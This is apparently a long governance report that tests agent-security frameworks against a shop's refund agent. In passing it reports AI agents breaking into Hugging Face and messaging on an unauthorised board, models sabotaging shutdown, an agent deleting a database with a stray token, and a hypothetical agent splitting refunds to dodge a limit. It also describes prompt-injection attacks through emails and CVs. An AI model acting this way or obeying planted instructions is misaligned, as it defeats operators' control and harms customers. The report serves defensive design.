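The profile also recommends that a person approve any communication that goes outside the organisation, to limit misinformation. This would change the refund agent more. The agent currently emails customers by itself, so an employee would have to approve its replies even if refunds remained automatic. The shop could reduce this work by using fixed reply templates, but it would be relying on its own judgement that approving a template is as good as approving each message.

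IMDA says more about whose authority an agent acts under. Every agent should have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and the organisation should link that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Records should show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. A central register of identities and permissions lets the organisation find agents that nobody needs any more. Permissions should be limited in scope, expire after a set time or session, and not be transferable to another agent.

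These rules directly address the causes of the PocketOS deletion. The agent used a long-lived token that someone had created for a different purpose. If the token had expired, or if Railway had accepted it only from the program it was meant for, finding the token would not have been enough to delete the database.

IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The refund agent works for the shop but acts on customers' requests, so applying the rule to each request would restrict the agent to the requesting customer's own orders.

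The shop could test such a boundary the way Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited. The testers used seven accounts with different access rights and tried to get information from four business areas. Over several turns, they moved from permitted questions to indirect ones about areas the account could not access. To check for leaks, they then compared the answers with those authorised users received.

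In another of IMDA's cases, Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, and the agent receives only reference numbers. A similar credential could limit the total amount the refund agent pays out each day. Keeping personal data away from the model would be harder, since customers write their names and addresses in their emails.

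IMDA accepts that current identity systems cannot yet handle all of this. Most assign fixed permissions to a single user, whereas an agent may act for several people with different permissions or create other agents to help it. OAuth 2.1 (an existing standard for granting access) and newer identity products for agents address part of the problem.

### Several agents working together

According to the Berkeley profile, an agent that is safe alone may contribute to harm when it works with others, so testers who attack the system should concentrate on interactions over several stages. The profile also recommends comparing the group's performance with that of single agents that each do part of the same task, so that an organisation can see whether a problem comes from one agent or from how the agents work together.

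According to PPC Land, the profile also recommends that organisations limit what agents can tell each other, to prevent covert channels, and keep traffic between agents separate from other network traffic. In July 2026, five months after the profile appeared, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. The recommendation addresses the right concern, but OpenAI already believed that its agents were isolated, so a rule against communication would have helped only if someone had also tested whether it worked.

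IMDA adds the management problem of agent sprawl, where an organisation creates agents faster than it can keep track of them. It also adopts the categories of miscoordination, conflict and collusion used earlier by Hammond and colleagues. In its example of conflict, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Both agents do what their designers intended, but the customer is promised a refund that the company doesn't pay. If the shop added a second agent that handled refunds, it would need to decide in advance which agent's decision is final.

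Agents should exchange messages with fixed fields instead of free text, to reduce misunderstandings. This also makes it harder for an instruction hidden in one agent's input to reach the next. IMDA recommends limiting shared memory and testing the agents separately and together, including with one of them compromised. It acknowledges that researchers are still studying how far groups of agents create new kinds of risk.

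### Oversight and shutdown

According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile divides oversight into three tiers. Automated systems monitor routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee handles the most critical issues. Other AI systems, called guardian agents, may watch agents in less serious settings. The tiers respond to a problem described in the profile, that agents can act faster and in greater numbers than people can review.

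Organisations can also require a person to step in after the agent has worked unsupervised for a set time or made a set number of calls to other systems, or when an event occurs, such as a request outside its scope. Stanford Law School objects that such a checkpoint can come too late, because the agent may already have made the important decisions by the time it reaches the threshold. Suppose the shop required a review after every 60 tool calls, and each refund took three calls to look up the order, make the payment and send the reply. Twenty refunds worth up to 4,000 euros could go out before anyone reviewed them.

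The objection is right about numerical thresholds but seems too broad as a criticism of the whole profile. PPC Land's summary includes measures that apply before an action, such as checking an agent's plans and approving messages to outsiders. The Stanford critique also recommends its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, which gives the author a reason to emphasise what the profile lacks. Either way, the shop should require approval before the refund agent makes any payment the shop would regret, and use thresholds only to catch unusual patterns.

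The profile recommends automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a risk threshold or accesses something outside its authority, with a manual method as a last resort. It cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. Stanford Law School argues that the profile doesn't explain how a shutdown mechanism would survive an agent that works around it. Another objection is that stopping one agent doesn't stop others to which it has already delegated work or given keys. The shop can avoid much of this difficulty by cancelling the payment key at the payment provider. That would block further refunds whether or not the agent cooperates, and stop any other program that uses the key.

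IMDA concentrates on which actions need approval and whether that approval is meaningful. It recommends checkpoints before high-stakes actions and before irreversible ones such as making payments and sending communications. The refund agent does both without approval. Under a strict reading of this advice, an employee would check every case, but IMDA also describes arrangements in which the agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The shop might therefore let the agent pay refunds of up to 20 euros automatically and require approval for larger ones.

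IMDA suggests measuring how often employees reject or change the agent's proposals, and how quickly they respond, to find out whether they are checking them. If an employee approves 300 refunds in an hour and rejects none, the employee probably isn't checking them. But a low rejection rate can also mean the agent is usually right. The shop could tell the difference by occasionally inserting a refund that an attentive employee should reject. If no one is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default.

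Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them or run commands. It explains complex commands in plain language and can ask again if a command looks riskier than a similar one the user has already approved. Microsoft advises showing the actual tool call. For the refund agent, that would mean taking the amount and recipient directly from the payment order.

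IMDA also recommends introducing agents gradually. GovTech first gave its coding agents only to its own employees, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It used this phase to prepare logging and other controls before giving other government agencies access. The shop could begin with verified customers and a limit of 50 euros, and raise the limit only after comparing a few months of the agent's decisions with those an employee would have made.

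IMDA's last area concerns the people who use agents or deal with them. Customers should learn at the start that they are dealing with an agent, what it can decide, and which person to contact if they disagree. Employees who work with agents need training in how agents fail, and enough practice to keep their own skills. If the shop had to switch off the refund agent after an attack, its staff would still need to know how to judge a claim and pay a refund.

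## What do security standards and government security guidance ask about an agent?

A security team treats the refund agent as an account that logs in to the shop's systems. The team wants to know who could misuse the account, what it can reach, and whether anyone could later reconstruct what it did. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* adds the question of whose authority the agent acts on, which rarely comes up when a person logs in. An employee logs in to do their own job, but the refund agent acts for the shop at a customer's request.

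Security specialists call such accounts non-human identities. Saul (2026), who heads an Amazon Web Services team that handles customers' security incidents, advises companies to list an AI system's keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong, and the refund agent has only a few of these to list.

| Credential | What a thief could do with it | Where the theft would show |
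|---|---|---|
| Account on the order database | Read customers' names, addresses and orders | The database's log |
| Key to the payment provider | Refund up to 300,000 euros of past orders | The provider's records |
| Account on the mail server | Read customers' emails and write to them as the shop | The mail server's log |

The last column does not list the agent's own log. That log records what the agent does, so a thief who used the payment key directly would leave no trace in it.

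An attacker can also misuse a credential without stealing it. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a test by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, on an assistant that managed a company's code. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant then copied sensitive internal code to that repository. The company's network rules did not stop the transfer because GitHub was an approved destination. A rule that allowed only the company's own GitHub account might have stopped it.

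Security specialists therefore put little trust in instructions to the model. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend having a separate program refuse every tool call unless a rule allows it. The shop's rule might allow a refund only if the order belongs to the sender, the amount is at most 200 euros, and no earlier refund attempt is on record. The last condition would also stop the agent from paying twice when the payment provider wrongly reports a failure, though an employee would then have to retry refunds that really did fail.

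### Low-risk tasks first

The joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* applies this view to agents in general. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May and published it with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance warns about excessive privileges, careless configuration, unpredicted behaviour, failures that spread between connected agents, and actions that nobody can trace afterwards.

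Several of these dangers can occur together, as in the guidance's procurement agent scenario. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the guidance focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory. The refund agent works alone, but an assessor can ask the same questions about its connections to the payment provider and the mail server.

The agencies advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also want organisations to start with low-risk tasks and extend autonomy in stages. Their intended audience helps explain this staged approach. TechInformed reports that the NSA has critical infrastructure and the defence sector particularly in mind, and a mistake in a power grid does more harm than a wrongful refund.

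The refund agent would not qualify as a first project, because it reads personal data and pays out money without approval. The shop could begin with an agent that answers questions about the refund policy and has no access to orders. The shop could then let the agent look up a verified customer's order, later propose refunds for an employee to approve, and finally pay small refunds without approval.

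The guidance leaves the shop to decide when to move to the next stage. If an employee checks 300 proposed refunds and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. An error rate that high may be acceptable for refunds of 20 euros but not for larger ones.

The advice makes more sense as a sequence for introducing tasks than as a permanent limit. A permanent limit would rule out most customer service, since even tracing a parcel requires a name and an address.

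### How an attacker would proceed

MITRE ATLAS describes attacks in more detail. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled this catalogue on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as stealing credentials or taking data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The catalogue also contains countermeasures and case studies.

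In autumn 2025, MITRE added a group of techniques specific to agents. They include poisoning an agent's memory or session context, changing its configuration, finding out which tools it has, and taking credentials from its configuration. Another is sending stolen data out through the agent's own tool calls, much as Mandiant's testers did with the code assistant.

An assessor can combine techniques into a plausible attack on the refund agent. An attacker who hides instructions in an email to steal another customer's address would have to get the agent to reveal its tools, look up that customer's order and put the address in its reply. The assessor then asks what would interrupt each step. Limiting the agent to the sender's own orders, for example, would block the lookup.

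An attacker could also use an add-on instead of the email. In February 2026, according to Help Net Security, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found add-ons for the agent OpenClaw that posed as automation packages but contained backdoors and password-stealing programs. If the shop installed a ready-made add-on for handling refunds, the assessor would have to check that too.

ATLAS has no method for grading likelihood or damage, so the shop would still have to decide which attacks to worry about. It also can't supply a list of phrases to block. Mostafavi points out that small changes in wording can lead an agent to make very different tool calls, so hostile text can get past filters that look for known patterns.

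A catalogue of attacks is also little help in finding failures that involve no attacker. In one of Mandiant's case studies, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in less than an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupting live business transactions. A spending limit would have reduced the damage, but an assessor who looked only for attackers might not have thought of one.

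### A management standard for information security

ISO/IEC 27001 covers such accidents as well as attacks, because it starts from the information an organisation needs to protect. It sets requirements for an information security management system, which the organisation uses to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information. The organisation assesses its risks, decides how to treat them, and records which controls it has adopted and why it left others out. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls in four groups: organisational, people, physical and technological. An accredited body can audit and certify the system.

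Many of the controls apply to agents, although they are not specific to them. An auditor might ask who is responsible for the refund agent's payment key, when someone last reviewed what the key allows, whether anyone could alter the log, and what the payment provider must do if the key leaks. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the shop could still pass the audit with a risky key.

The result of an audit depends on how precisely the auditor asks about backups. PocketOS would have passed a check on whether it had backups, even though its agent could delete them. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend keeping backups that nobody can alter in storage that the agent's credentials cannot access.

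A certificate covers only the part of the organisation named in its scope. A software company could hold one for its data centre while the team that builds its agents falls outside that scope. If the shop bought its refund agent from a vendor, it should ask for the certificate and read its scope.

Some of the refund agent's failures fit the standard poorly. If a customer lies convincingly about a broken vase and gets a 150-euro refund, no information has leaked, the payment record is accurate and every system is still running. The shop has lost money because the agent made a bad decision, but this is closer to ordinary fraud than to an information security breach.

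### NIST's work on agent security

NIST spent much of 2026 working out what agents add to these older concerns. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a request for information on how to secure agents. The request covered hostile content that agents read, models with planted weaknesses, and agents that cause harm without an attacker. In March, NIST (2026) published the centre's report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, based on three workshops and a literature review. The report organises gaps and open questions for further research, so it offers the shop less help in deciding how to monitor its agent.

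Another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), plans to examine how organisations identify agents, verify their identity and decide what they may do, according to CDO Magazine's *NCCoE Targets Agentic AI Risks in 2026 Cybersecurity Roadmap* (2026).

NIST's most practical advice for the shop comes from a blog post of August 2026, which @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* summarises in Japanese. NIST warns against letting an agent use a person's login, because nobody can then tell which of them acted. It also warns about long-lived keys, which people often leave unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent may find these keys and use them to extend its access, as happened at PocketOS. Like IMDA, NIST prefers short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. Organisations can also tie a token to the program that received it, which makes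 a stolen copy much harder to use.

NIST shares Microsoft's concern about people who face too many approval requests, and compares the problem to repeated login prompts on a phone. Figures from the identity security company BeyondTrust suggest that approval requests could pile up quickly. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article that BeyondTrust sponsored, reports that coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten commands per request.

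NIST describes one alternative, a "flight plan", which is a range of actions that a person approves in advance. The system stops the agent if it goes outside that range. For each email the refund agent handles, the plan might allow it to look up one order, refund no more than the price paid, and send one reply to the address on the order. Hidden instructions to look up someone else's order would then fail even if no employee noticed them.

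Companies may want more from the US government than blog posts and research plans. In IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, David Soto, security chief at the cybersecurity company Trellix, calls the government's efforts "barely starting" and wants the government to adapt existing rules to agents.

### The October 2026 key practices

NIST's most detailed document on agents that act against their operators' wishes is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. NIST, the NSA and CISA published it on 16 October 2026, after a summer in which several AI companies reported that models had escaped their test environments. "Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order had told agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI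 also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and centre on what the agencies call a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes this as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or safeguards its operator uses to limit its task or keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. One of the document's examples is an unauthorised financial transaction.

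The table applies the definition to the refund agent. The classifications are interpretations, since the agencies had a different kind of agent in mind.

| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent splits a 500-euro refund into three payments to get around the 200-euro limit | Yes | Nobody told it to evade the limit |
| It breaks into a courier's website to check a delivery | Yes | Nobody told it to, and the courier also suffers a cybersecurity incident |
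| It misreads an honest email and pays 150 euros that aren't due | Probably not | The payment is a mistake within its task |
| Hidden instructions in an email make it pay a wrongful refund | No | An attacker directed the action |
| A thief uses the leaked payment key | No | The agent did nothing |

Such incidents seem rare in some settings. According to Lebanon24, one laboratory disclosed six in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute's much higher rate is not comparable because the institute used different tasks and counted incidents differently.

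Many of the practices, such as least privilege and strict limits on network access, are familiar from computer security. Others assume that the agent itself may work against the controls. Operators should keep logs out of agents' reach, treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the system that monitors it, and expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They should also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it shouldn't.

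The shop could apply this idea with little effort by adding an invented customer to its order database. No genuine email would mention that customer's order, so if the agent looked it up, something would have led it away from its task.

Operators should also keep records of actions the system refused. If the refund agent tried to pay 250 euros and the tool blocked it, no money would be lost, but repeated attempts would be an early warning. The agencies use a separate term, "near-miss", for events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

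After an incident, operators should pause similar agents, cancel any credentials the agent accessed, and rebuild the affected systems. Before restarting, they should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. Senior leaders should allow the work to resume only if they are satisfied with the remaining risk.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a NIST workshop in May 2026, where participants warned that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent with access to many services. To contain the refund agent, the shop would have to cancel all three of its credentials. Saul recommends working out beforehand what a company can isolate without stopping its business. The agent should have its own payment key, because if it shares one with the shop's employees, cancelling that key would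 stop their refunds too.

### Two objections to the practices

In December 2026, Parnes, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, objected that the document's definition of a control incident leaves out actions caused by prompt injection, and that its list of layers for operators to monitor leaves out identity.

National Law Review confirms his reading of the definition. The document treats actions resulting from prompt injection, or from a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, as instructed. It excludes them because the two cases need different responses. An agent that evades a limit unprompted may do so again under any operator, and its developer may need to change how it trains the model. If an attacker directed the action, the first task is to find out how the attacker's text reached the agent. The document also builds on SP 800-61, NIST's existing guidance for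 cybersecurity incidents, which still applies when the agent has been the victim of an attack.

However, the distinction is hard to apply during an incident. The BeyondTrust expert in Lebanon24's summary notes that investigators usually don't know an agent's intent at that point. They know which credentials it used, what those credentials allowed and what the log recorded. If the shop found 30 suspicious refunds, it should immediately cancel the payment key and preserve the evidence, then determine later whether an email had caused them.

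Parnes is also right about the list of layers, which consists of the model, the software that runs the agent, the host machine and the network. But the rest of the document does address identity. The agencies recommend limiting access and cancelling credentials, and they refer to a NIST report on protecting identity tokens. The BeyondTrust expert considers identity the document's strongest subject, although the word rarely appears. Both critics work for companies that sell security products, and BeyondTrust's business in particular depends on identity.

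The omission still matters for detecting an incident. In October 2026, OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys to outside AI providers had been exposed. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the company that issued a key can cancel it, usually at the request of an account holder who may not know about the leak. The refund agent's payment key has the same problem. A thief could use it from another computer without any of the shop's four layers showing anything unusual, so the shop would need alerts from its payment provider.

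Monitoring the agent's identity would not be enough either. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that it can miss prompt injection, since a hijacked agent still uses its own valid credentials. At the shop, only the email and the agent's steps would show what had happened.

The document's stated scope partly answers the criticism. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA describes the document's audience as organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". Companies that deploy agents can use the practices too, but the agencies did not write them mainly for a shop that receives hostile emails. This scope justifies the definition better than it justifies the monitoring layers, because an agent under test can also find a stray credential.

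Under the practices in Parnes's paper, operators should also notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. This helps only once the operator knows what its agent has done. For example, Hugging Face had to start responding to the July break-in before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents.

NIST plans to fill some of these gaps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update SP 800-61 and to write guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents. The SP 800-61 update would have one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. The first part would cover a hostile email sent to the refund agent, and the second, if NIST writes it, would cover the agent misreading an honest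 email.

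## Where do agent methods, general frameworks and security standards overlap and diverge?

Agent methods, general frameworks and security standards often use the same terms. For example, TrustX ARC grades an agent on human oversight, the EU AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, and security agencies explain how attackers get around it. Several organisations have published crosswalks, which are tables that match the items of one framework to those of another. A company could use one to avoid repeating the same work for each framework, but how much work this saves depends on the criteria used to match items.

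### Counting headings

Satta Chiris and Mishra surveyed eleven AI governance frameworks to choose AURA's core dimensions. They report that all eleven cover accountability or governance, ten cover fairness or bias, nine cover privacy and nine cover human oversight. They take this as a sign of growing international consensus. Their suggested weighting gives the core dimensions half the total score, so the survey affects how AURA rates agents.

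The table behind the survey lists the dimensions of each framework in a row, so anyone can recount.

| Theme | Reported | Rows that name it | Rows on a looser reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability or governance | 11 | 4 name accountability | 7, with any governance other than data governance |
| Fairness or bias | 10 | 8 | 9, with UNESCO's "inclusion" |
| Privacy or data protection | 9 | 4 | 5, with data governance |
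| Human oversight or autonomy | 9 | 4 name oversight | 5, with "autonomy" |

Even on a generous count, fairness appears in fewer than ten rows of the table, because the rows for ISO/IEC 42001 and the Cooperative AI Foundation's report on multi-agent risks contain nothing resembling it. The NIST row also omits accountability, which is part of one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The reported counts may therefore come from a fuller reading of the frameworks than the table shows, but readers can't check this.

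Even a correct count would be a doubtful way to choose dimensions for an agent. The eleven frameworks include a law, a UNESCO recommendation and KPMG's guide to managing model risk, and the method counts them equally. None of the rows mentions permissions or reversibility, so the count would not have produced reversibility, which is one of the five dimensions in AURA's own sign-up example.

### Comparisons by the makers of a method

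Khoo and colleagues compare GovTech ARC with three alternatives. One adapts TRiSM, a framework for trust, risk and security management, to multi-agent systems. It offers general metrics and controls, but they find it doesn't help an organisation work out which risks matter for a particular agent. Dimensional governance tracks a system's decision authority, process autonomy and accountability, and adds controls when the system crosses a threshold. They find the idea appealing but think the dimensions are hard to quantify and the thresholds hard to set. They object that security threat modelling, such as MAESTRO, is too complex for developers without security training and that its controls rely heavily on human oversight.

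GovTech ARC also needs thresholds, and raising one from 3 to 4 can remove a serious risk from the list. Its register also relies on people for important controls, such as approving high-impact actions. Its ease of use for ordinary developers is an advantage, but a company with trained threat modellers would give that less weight than Khoo and colleagues do.

OWASP's comparisons with the NIST AI RMF have a different weakness, because sources disagree about which of the framework's four functions AIVSS serves. OWASP connects it to all four: its scoring roles to Govern, its list of risks to Map, its scores to Measure, and the decisions that follow from them to Manage. *AAGATE* (2025), which describes an open-source platform for governing agents, puts AIVSS under Measure only, alongside SSVC, a procedure for deciding how urgently to act on a software flaw. The platform uses MAESTRO for Map and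 a guide to running test attacks on agents for Manage, although test attacks would fit just as well under Measure.

Both arrangements are valid because the four functions are broad enough to hold almost anything, so the label "aligned with NIST" is little guide to what a method covers. The Measure function applies to all seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including fairness and privacy, while AIVSS scores security flaws. A shop could score every security flaw in its refund agent and still not know whether the agent refuses valid claims more often when customers write in a second language.

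The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also uses the four functions as headings to compare several frameworks. It separates detailed operational documents, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and Singapore's AI Verify, from broader ones. Common headings make a long comparison readable, but if they come from one framework, that framework will seem complete, and it is easy to miss topics it has no heading for, such as an agent's permissions.

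A crosswalk is more useful when it lists what doesn't match. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) maps the AIUC-1 requirements, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications and back. It also identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or stronger requirements, including agent identity, containment while the agent runs, and proof of where components come from. A company that already follows AIUC-1 can start with those areas.

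OWASP published version 0.8 of its AIVSS scoring system with a separate crosswalk to AIUC-1. AIUC-1 matches both of OWASP's lists, but this does not mean that two independent groups have confirmed its coverage. The Underwriting Company collaborated on the AIVSS document, and OWASP says that the Top 10 derives from the AIVSS list and is not independent validation of it.

The largest of these tables is OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. It works well as an index. An assessor who has found a vulnerability can see where to look for controls, but still has to read each control to learn whether it solves the problem.

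### Why a matched heading can mislead

Dhiman compares ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF and the EU AI Act in a table of eight shared domains, and explains what such tables lose. The row for data governance and quality pairs the data controls in an annex to ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 10 of the Act, since both deal with the quality of an AI system's data.

Suppose the shop has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and then builds an agent that ranks job applicants. To meet the standard, the shop might have a company-wide procedure for checking data, which an auditor has reviewed. Article 10 applies to each high-risk system, so the shop also needs records about the data behind this agent, including an evaluation of bias. The procedure would help the shop produce those records but wouldn't replace them. Dhiman concludes that the mapping between organisational controls and legal duties is many-to-many. One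 control may support several duties, and one duty may need several controls plus evidence from the system itself.

He also warns against treating a voluntary certificate as proof of compliance with the law. Under the Act, a company that follows an official harmonised standard will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Those standards have been slow to arrive, which was one of the stated reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Until they exist, the shop has to show compliance separately.

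Dhiman's remedy is to link every control to the exact clause or article it serves and to the evidence that it works. This takes more effort than making a table of headings, and he acknowledges that no field study has tested it. But it lets a reviewer see that there is evidence for the ISO column but not for the Article 10 column.

### The three kinds of document side by side

The table below compares kinds of document rather than individual texts, so most cells have exceptions. The table includes the most important ones.

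| | Agent-specific methods | General frameworks | Security standards and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit assessed** | One agent; in AURA one action, in AIVSS one flaw | An AI system and its purpose, or the organisation that manages it | An organisation's information, systems and accounts, or an attacker's techniques |
| **Trigger** | A planned deployment, or a change to the agent | Adoption of the framework; under the EU AI Act, the system's intended purpose | An audit, a request for access, a new threat or an incident |
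| **Permissions** | Usually one of several grades | Left to the organisation, except in the extensions for agents | A central concern, through least privilege and short-lived credentials |
| **Reversibility** | A grade in TrustX ARC, a possible dimension in AURA, not a factor in AIVSS | Left to the organisation; IMDA makes it a risk factor | Backups, and approval before irreversible actions |
| **Fairness and rights** | No grade in TrustX ARC; biased decisions are a hazard in GovTech ARC | A central concern | Mostly limited to protecting personal data |
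| **Attackers** | One cause of failure among several; the main concern in AIVSS | One topic among many | The main concern, though ISO/IEC 27001 also covers accidents |
| **Output** | A list of risks, a tier or a score | A documented process, a certificate or a legal class | Required or recommended protections, a certificate or a catalogue of attacks |
| **Legal force** | None of its own | Binding only for the EU AI Act, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover | Usually voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |

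Agent methods, general frameworks and security standards all include documents that call for human oversight, logs, a responsible person and repeated assessment. An organization can often meet several of these demands with one measure, provided it checks what the measure is meant to do under each document.

Human oversight is treated the least uniformly of the four. In TrustX ARC, having a person approve every action lowers an agent's autonomy grade. An agent that issues refunds would get the lower grade even if the employee approving them never read them, because the rubric doesn't measure how carefully that person checks. The EU AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems, whatever their autonomy. Security specialists treat approval as a control that an attacker might defeat.

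Logs are easier to share across frameworks. TrustX ARC recommends them from the lowest tier, the Act requires them for high-risk systems, and the October 2026 key practices add that they should be out of the agent's reach and include refused actions. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) calls for records of changes in the agent's state, its actions, its decisions and escalations, and every human intervention. The shop can use one log for all of these frameworks if it designs the log to meet the strictest demands.

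The documents assign responsibility at different levels. The Act makes the shop responsible as both provider and deployer. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the shop to assign roles within its management system, and identity specialists want a named owner for each agent. The shop could satisfy the Act and the standard and still have no employee available on a Sunday who knows how to cancel the payment key.

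OWASP proposes a senior board that decides which classes of agent a company may use, and a separate committee that rates each agent as high, moderate or low risk. The board would include the heads of security, legal, privacy and compliance. That may suit a bank, but in a small company one or two people would have to do the work of both groups.

The triggers for a new assessment complement each other. Liu and colleagues call for a new assessment after changes to the agent, and OWASP adds scheduled reviews and new attack patterns as triggers. If a researcher published a new way to hide instructions in emails, the shop would have to reassess its refund agent under OWASP's rule, even though nobody had changed the agent. Under the Act, the most important trigger is a new purpose.

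Agent methods, general frameworks and security standards diverge most on permissions and fairness, and the refund agent has a problem in each area. A security team would find the agent's overly broad payment key by listing its credentials, but TrustX ARC gives the agent the same grade for action authority however much the key allows. If the agent wrongly refuses customers who write in a second language, a list of credentials would not reveal the problem, but the general frameworks give a reason to look for it.

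### Where the orderings cross

These differences can reverse how two agents rank. The table compares the refund agent with an agent that reads job applications and gives a recruiter a ranked list. The ranking agent can't write to any system or contact anyone, and it works only when the recruiter asks. It resembles the decision support system, one of Liu and colleagues' seven examples, so the table uses their scores for that type. The table also includes Huang's grid that multiplies access by autonomy.

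| | Refund agent | Applicant-ranking agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk | High-risk |
| TrustX ARC, personal data graded as regulated | Tier 3, average 2.17 | Tier 3, average 1.42 |
| TrustX ARC, personal data graded as confidential | Tier 3, average 2.08 | Tier 2, average 1.33 |
| Huang's grid, from 1 to 9 | 9 | 1 |

The crossing is clear in Huang's grid, but in TrustX ARC it depends on how the assessor grades personal data. An assessor who treats names and addresses as regulated data for the refund agent must treat the ranking agent's job applications the same way, which puts both agents in Tier 3. Grading personal data as confidential instead moves the ranking agent down to Tier 2, but the refund agent stays in Tier 3 because of its four other scores of 3 and its L5 autonomy. The ranking agent has the lower average with either grade.

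Both orderings make sense. Employment is on the Act's list because a biased ranking can deprive people of jobs, and an agent can cause this harm without any power over other systems. None of the twelve TrustX dimensions concerns fairness, and the method's checklist of additional risk factors doesn't mention hiring. The Act's list has no entry for software that pays out a shop's money.

The ranking agent also shows that limiting an agent's powers doesn't always prevent harm from attackers. An applicant could hide an instruction in their CV telling the model to rank them first. Meta's Rule of Two would let the agent work without supervision because it has only two of the three properties. It reads untrusted text and sees private data, but it can't change anything or send anything out. The attack works anyway, because the recruiter acts on the list. Blocking the agent's access to other systems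 would protect those systems but not the other applicants.

Dhiman notes that a system may be legally high-risk even when a measurement in context finds a modest remaining risk, or the reverse. He recommends recording each verdict separately instead of averaging them. Averaging might rate both of these agents as medium, which could hide the legal duties attached to the ranking agent and the urgent need to restrict the refund agent's payment key.

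### Are the general frameworks enough?

Liu and colleagues argue that established frameworks may not cover agents, either because the frameworks are voluntary or because they appeared too early. They say the EU AI Act doesn't consider agents because lawmakers passed it before agents became common.

The argument from voluntariness is weak because TrustX ARC is voluntary too. The argument from age is better, but it doesn't hold for the Act's risk classes, which depend on what a system is for. An agent that ranks applicants is high-risk whether or not anyone had such agents in mind when drafting the list. Liu and colleagues also drew on the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act, among other sources, for their twelve dimensions, so the older documents evidently contained something that applies to agents.

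Their strongest example comes from banking. They report that US Federal Reserve guidance on managing the risks of models explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that relied on it alone would have no guidance for its agents. Yet Liu and colleagues cite the same guidance as a reason to put every customer-facing transaction agent in at least Tier 2, which is hard to reconcile with the exclusion.

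Help Net Security's opinion piece *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* takes the opposing view that the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 already provide the structure, and companies need only apply it through the systems that manage identities and access. Under this approach, each agent has an owner, a stated purpose, limited access and a date for review or retirement. Temporary agents expire automatically, and the security team can withdraw permissions at once instead of waiting for a quarterly review.

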